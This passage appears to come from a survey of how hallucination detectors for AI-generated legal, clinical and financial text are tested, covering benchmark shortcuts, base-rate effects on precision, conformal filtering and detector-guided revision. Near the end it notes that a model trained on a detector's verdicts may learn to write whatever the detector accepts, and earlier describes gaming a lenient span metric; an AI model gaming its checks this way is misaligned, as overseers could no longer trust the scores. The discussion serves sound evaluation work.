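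Five of the six systems had their lowest recall on wrong pages, although misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect according to the paper's conclusion. Part of the difficulty was that about a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Verma gave the models the text of the cited page and they still accepted many wrong pages.

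The near-perfect scores for non-existent cases are probably too optimistic. To make sure the citations were false, the researchers used series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A checker with a list of real series could reject these without looking for the case, but a citation that a chatbot invents will usually name a real series.

A missing database entry doesn't show that a case is invented. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, many of them with numbers from commercial databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the 132 as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. Claude Code often searched for the opinion by its content, which can confirm that the case exists but leaves the citation number unchecked. "Not found in this database" would be a more accurate verdict than "does not exist".

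GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. However, the checks revealed more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe". The researchers had to correct their answer key because they had assumed the original briefs contained no such errors.

### Why the scores differ so much

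An accuracy of 97% on PARCEL and an F1 of 68.8% on the brief excerpts don't show that one set of models is much better than the other. The tasks have little in common:

| | PARCEL | Page test by Verma | Excerpt test by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to check | One claim | One citation in a paragraph | A whole excerpt |
| Source | Full opinion supplied | Cited page supplied | The checker must find it |
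| Output | One of three labels | Yes or no | Every wrong passage |
| Best result | 97% accuracy | 61% recall for wrong pages in opinions, or 83% with the rewritten prompt | F1 of 68.8% |

A checker that has to search for an opinion can fail before it starts judging. PARCEL always includes the right opinion in the prompt, but in the excerpt test a checker may find no opinion, or one without page numbers. Search tools still help a great deal, and GPT-5's recall was only 58.2% without them.

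Checking a whole excerpt also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose 25 of 100 citations contain one error each, close to the proportion in the excerpts, and a checker makes the right decision 97% of the time. If it makes one decision per citation, it finds about 24 errors and raises about two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94. If it separately checks the name, number, page and content of each citation, it makes 400 decisions, 375 of them about correct parts. It still finds about 24 errors but raises about 11 false alarms, so its F1 falls to 0.80 even though each decision is as accurate as before.

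A law firm can bring its checks closer to PARCEL's conditions by using software to look up each citation, fetch the opinion from a commercial database and search the cited page for the quoted words. A language model then only has to judge whether the passage supports the proposition. People who represent themselves in court usually can't access those databases, so their results are likely to be closer to those of the excerpt test.

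## How detectors are tested, and what their scores mean in use

A detector that finds 90% of the errors in a published test may find a much smaller share in a hospital, and most of its flags there may be false alarms. Its score depends on which kinds of errors the test contains and how common they are, and both usually differ in the text that the hospital's own model produces.

### Natural, provoked and injected errors

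Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort test sets by the origin of their errors. For a natural set, such as RAGTruth, a model does its ordinary task and people look for errors in the results. For a semi-natural set, researchers provoke the model into making errors, for example by withholding the text that contains the answer. A synthetic set, such as HaluEval, contains errors that researchers created on purpose.

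Researchers inject errors because natural ones are hard to collect. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to label. The software that injects an error can label it by recording which words it changed.

But synthetic errors reflect the method that produced them, so a detector that scores well on them won't necessarily score well on natural errors, as Belikova and Rykov point out. The risk is greatest when the same generator produces both the training and test errors, as it did for CuraView's judge.

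### How common natural errors are

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted naturally occurring errors in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, with different prompts and workflows. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements.

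Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 84 of the 191 (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 191, 43% were inventions and another 30% negated a clinically relevant fact.

This rate of 1.47% is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with the rate in the Charité study, where models hallucinated in about a quarter of their summaries. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors occur independently, about 35% of notes contain at least one.

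Results also differed widely between prompts, which the average does not show. One prompt led to 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When the researchers had the same model list the facts in each transcript before writing the note, the number rose to 54. Another version, which made the model fill in a fixed structure, led to 3.

The 18 experiments account for all 450 notes, so the 1.47% seems to include one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and one in which the model revised notes that already contained errors. It is therefore not the error rate of any single system. All the authors worked for Tortus AI and used its product prompts as the baseline. The model dates from 2023.

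*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports errors per document. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, chose 100 hospital stays at random and had a language model write the narrative part of each discharge summary. Physicians who didn't know which narratives came from the model found an average of 2.91 errors in each one it wrote and 1.82 in each one written by the patients' own physicians.

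These totals include omissions, which a faithfulness detector can't find. The ward-round records in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of patients with acute poisoning, allow the same breakdown for newer models:

| Text and writer | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Inventions | Total per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge narrative, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 2.91 |
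| Discharge narrative, physicians | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 1.82 |
| Ward-round record, GPT-5.1 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Ward-round record, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.62 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 2.56 |
| Ward-round record, physicians | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.38 |

Without the omissions, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians shrinks from 1.09 errors per narrative to 0.20. In both studies, the models invented about as much as the physicians did. As in the VeriFact data, some of what the physicians seemed to invent may be true but missing from the notes.

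In the discharge narratives, the model's errors and the physicians' errors had almost the same average potential for harm, at 1.35 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 7. The model's narratives as a whole scored higher for potential harm (0.84 against 0.36), probably because they contained more errors.

### Answer length in PHANTOM

The PHANTOM benchmark consists of questions about long financial documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), such as annual reports. Its builders took passages of about 500 tokens and had Llama 3.3 70B write a faithful and a hallucinated answer to a question about each one. Experts checked some of the results. The builders then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, so that a detector has to find the evidence.

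A detector can do fairly well on PHANTOM without finding any evidence. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Many of the faithful answers are just a figure or a phrase from the filing:

| Length in words | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
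| Faithful answers | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 |
| Hallucinated answers | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 |

A program that flags every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the hallucinated answers and pass more than half of the faithful ones, whose median length is 25 words. Its balanced accuracy would therefore be above 75%, even though it doesn't use the filings. Running a detector without the source would expose this shortcut, and making both answers in each pair the same length would prevent it.

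#### Nine types of injected error

Chen, Zhu and Wang also created new errors for PHANTOM's questions. For each of 454 questions, a language model tried to write nine hallucinated answers, each of a different type. A separate check then tested whether each answer was hallucinated. For one type, imitations of PHANTOM's original errors, only 66.3% of attempts succeeded, so without the check about a third of those answers would have had the wrong label.

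A language-model detector then judged the answers. The share of hallucinated answers that it missed varied widely between types, seven of which appear here:

| Type of error | Hallucinated answers | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of PHANTOM's original errors | 301 | 46.8 |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2 |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4 |
| Wrong name or entity | 357 | 17.6 |
| Wrong date or period | 441 | 11.1 |
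| Wrong number | 400 | 6.8 |
| Regulatory error | 452 | 5.3 |

The same detector would have a recall of about 95% on a test with only regulatory errors and 53% on one with only imitations of PHANTOM's errors. A single recall figure is an average over the mix of errors the test's builders chose. A bank would need to know the mix of errors its own model makes.

The detector also missed more errors when an answer differed more from the correct one, so a single swapped number was easier to detect than a mostly rewritten answer. If this holds for other detectors, tests made of small edits will overstate how well they detect looser, more natural errors. The result is uncertain even for this detector, because the paper's two breakdowns conflict. One shows perfect accuracy on errors of date or period, while the other shows that the detector missed 11.1% of them.

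The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. A program that labelled every answer "hallucinated" would score 89.4%, because 3,654 of the 4,085 answers were hallucinated. Overall accuracy understates the detector's performance on such an uneven set. The miss rates imply that it missed about 800 hallucinated answers, which leaves only about a dozen false alarms among the 431 other answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, would then be about 88%, compared with 50% for the program.

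Even that false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary answers, because the 431 answers counted as faithful come from failed attempts to write hallucinations rather than attempts to answer correctly.

Chen, Zhu and Wang then rewrote the prompt so that the detector first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then names the type. Accuracy rose to 95.6%, but the new prompt also includes the correct answer, so the detector can compare two short answers instead of searching a filing. An analyst who already had the correct answer would not need to ask the model, so the 95.6% does not show how well the detector would perform in real use.

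### Where an error begins and ends

Some detectors mark the exact words that are wrong, and their scores depend heavily on how the test treats differences in where the marked text starts and ends. If the dose is wrong in "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily", one annotator may mark only "300 mg" and another the whole sentence.

Belikova and Rykov measured how closely people agree with one another, using 154 texts that several people had each annotated. They treated one person's marks as the detector's output and the majority view of the others as the answer key. The average F1 was 0.288 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.653 when they measured the overlap in characters. A detector with an F1 of 0.3 for exact boundaries may therefore be about as good as a person.

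They also propose a more lenient score, which counts any mark inside an annotated passage as correct. A detector could exploit this by marking a single character in each passage. When they tested this, the marks covered 3.1% of the annotated text and still scored a perfect 1.000, so they recommend reporting an overlap score as well.

### Rare errors and false alarms

How often a detector's flags are right depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of sentences with an error, r the detector's recall and f the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags, then:

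precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

As an illustration, take a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and give it 10,000 sentences. At the 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 147 of the sentences contain errors. The detector catches about 132 of them and wrongly flags about 493 of the other 9,853, so only about one flag in five is right. The same detector looks very different when errors are more common:

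| Sentences with an error | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 132 of 147 | 493 | 21% |
| 8% | 720 of 800 | 460 | 61% |
| 50% (balanced test) | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 | 95% |

Many test sets in this field, including HaluEval and K-FinHallu, are balanced, which makes detectors easier to compare. However, a detector with 95% precision on such a set could have only 21% precision in a clinic where unsupported statements are much rarer.

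In the 1.47% case, a doctor reading 29-sentence notes would encounter about 1.4 false alarms per note and a real error in roughly every third note. If the detector is equally likely to catch major and minor errors, only about one flag in 11 concerns a major error. For half of all flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.3%.

The detector could still be useful. A doctor who checks only the flagged sentences finds an error in one of every five, compared with one in every 68 when reading the notes without the detector. The flagged sentences make up about 6% of the text and contain 90% of the errors. The error rate among the unflagged sentences is 0.16%.

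#### A test on real peer reviews

The illustration assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5% when the detector moves from the test to real text. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it probably rose. The study covers reviews of scientific papers, where the source record is the paper under review. The researchers used a language model to inject errors into human-written reviews from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to detect them.

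On a roughly balanced test of NeurIPS reviews, the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 85%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The researchers then checked 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. A version trained only on errors injected into ICLR reviews found all 20, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%.

If that rate is per review and the 20 errors were in 20 different reviews, the detector raised about 252 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags were right. The rarity of errors explains much of the fall from 96%, but with a false-alarm rate of 4%, about 30% of the flags would still have been right.

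The change of conference probably explains little of the rise in false alarms, because it lowered F1 on injected errors only from 0.90 to 0.86. More likely, the rise occurred because the real reviews were messier. For the benchmark, Lin and colleagues had kept only reviews that agreed with the conference's final assessment of the paper. They also found that some false alarms in real reviews came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims from the paper under review.

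The detector found all 20 natural errors, which suggests that training on injected errors can help it find natural ones. With so few errors, though, its true recall could be as low as 83%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A hospital could choose its threshold by trial and error, but a method called conformal filtering offers a statistical guarantee. It removes low-scoring claims from each text so that, in a chosen share of texts, every remaining claim is right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for summaries of patient charts:

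1. Collect n summaries for calibration and split them into claims.
2. Have a detector give each claim a score for support, and have experts label each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each summary, note the highest score of any unsupported claim. Removing every claim with that score or a lower one would leave only supported claims. If the summary has no unsupported claims, note 0.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the n noted scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
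5. In each new summary, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold and join the rest into a text.

With 50 summaries and a failure rate of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. Suppose the 46th score is 0.85. In the earlier toy chart example, the claim about high blood pressure scored 0.97, so it stays. The wrong aspirin dose, which scored 0.02, is removed, as is the correct statement that the man left on half his previous metformin dose, which scored 0.21.

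The guarantee comes from ranking each summary by the highest score among its unsupported claims. The new summary's place in this ranking is unknown, but if it is the same kind of text as the 50 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places. The chance that it is among the lowest 46 is therefore at least 46/51, or 90.2%, and in that case the filter removes all its unsupported claims.

The method needs more data for stricter targets. With 50 summaries, a 1% failure rate puts the threshold at position 51, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. The method needs at least 99 summaries to set a threshold for that rate.

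The guarantee applies to the average over many summaries, so it can hold even when many summaries for the most complicated patients fail, as long as few of the others do. An empty summary also counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how many outputs still contained any claims and how many true claims were kept. At strict settings, many outputs were empty, and few true claims remained with any of the scoring methods.

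#### When the calibration data differ

The argument about ranks assumes that the new text could have swapped places with any of the calibration texts without changing the probabilities, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The argument fails if the new texts differ systematically from the calibration texts.

Chen and colleagues broke this condition in two ways, using biographies based on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and questions from web searches. They first calibrated the threshold on GPT-4's claims and applied it to text from smaller open models. The share of fully correct outputs could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large for mathematics. Some entailment classifiers still met the target with one of the models, but only by deleting many true claims. They behaved differently with other models.

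In another test, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct outputs dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but the threshold became so strict that many more outputs were empty. A user also wouldn't know the right proportion in advance.

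The study used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to label most of the claims. It also gave the generator reference material meant to be sufficient for the answer. A real search can miss relevant documents, so conditions in a hospital could be harder. The study's results still suggest that the detector in the filter can be small, because an entailment classifier did as well as or better than language-model judges on the biographies, with far less computation.

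If a hospital changes its prompt or model, that may invalidate the guarantee. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the number of hallucinations in 25 notes ranged from 3 to 54 across prompt versions. A threshold calibrated on one version would have no guarantee for another, so the hospital would need to label a new calibration set after each change.

### Using a detector to revise text or train a model

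Conformal filtering can only delete claims, but a detector can also guide corrections. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to turn hospital records into plain-language summaries for patients. A detector marked suspect passages and the model rewrote them, and this repeated until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit.

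The researchers tried two detectors. The first, MedCAT, links medical terms in the summary and the source to standard vocabularies and flags those without a match. The second was a language-model judge with written guidelines for labelling errors.

The revisions also served as training data. Each first draft was paired with its revised summary, and direct preference optimisation trained the model to prefer the revised one. This training needs no human labels, and the trained model writes its summary in one pass without a detector.

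Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced each summary then counted the errors. Two of them annotated every summary, and the team resolved their disagreements:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Not addressed | Contradicted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the language-model judge | 17 | 5 | 22 |
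| Training on summaries by clinicians | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Training on pairs from MedCAT revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on the detector's revisions roughly halved the number of errors. Training on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled it, perhaps because a model that imitates clinicians learns to add unsourced details.

The numbers are small, so the fall from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, though the fall to 15 is harder to explain that way. The researchers also report the best detector for each method, which favours their results a little. The clinicians' rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5 after the preference training, so the model probably didn't reduce its errors just by leaving out important content.

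Preference training reduced only the number of statements that the record didn't address. The number of contradictions stayed at 8, so their share of the errors rose from 28% to 53%. One possible reason is that MedCAT looks for unmatched terms, and a wrong statement about a drug that appears in the record has no unmatched term to flag. Revision with MedCAT left only one contradiction, but revision without any detector left only two, so MedCAT may have contributed little to the reduction.

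### Why another detector should score the result

Once a detector has guided the revisions, its score no longer measures how many errors remain. In the illustration with 10,000 sentences, suppose a model corrects all 132 erroneous sentences that the detector caught, and revises the false alarms so that they stay correct but are no longer flagged. The detector now flags nothing, but the text still contains the 15 erroneous sentences it missed.

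The true error rate has fallen from 1.47% to 0.15%, which is a good result, but the detector's score of zero is wrong. The score could also hide new errors, because the model has rewritten about 493 sentences that were already correct, and each rewrite could introduce a mistake. If the process repeats until the detector flags nothing, any new errors left will be ones it misses.

Training can make the problem worse if the model learns to write whatever the detector accepts, as may have happened in the HaluEval experiment by Chundru and Biswas. Seethakantha and colleagues measured a fall in errors with blinded clinicians, which is stronger evidence than a fall measured by the detector itself.

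It is better to score with a different detector, preferably one built on another model and trained on other data. Two detectors can still share a weakness, such as failing to flag plausible inventions, so clinicians also need to check a random sample that includes unflagged sentences. That sample has to be large. A sample of 2,000 sentences contains about 29 errors at an error rate of 1.47%, but only three at 0.15%.

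The training also makes the detector's earlier test results outdated. A detector that is good at finding invented details but poor at finding contradictions would have lower recall on the trained model's summaries, where more than half of the errors are contradictions. Before using the detector on the trained model, a hospital would have to remeasure its recall and false-alarm rate on that model's text.
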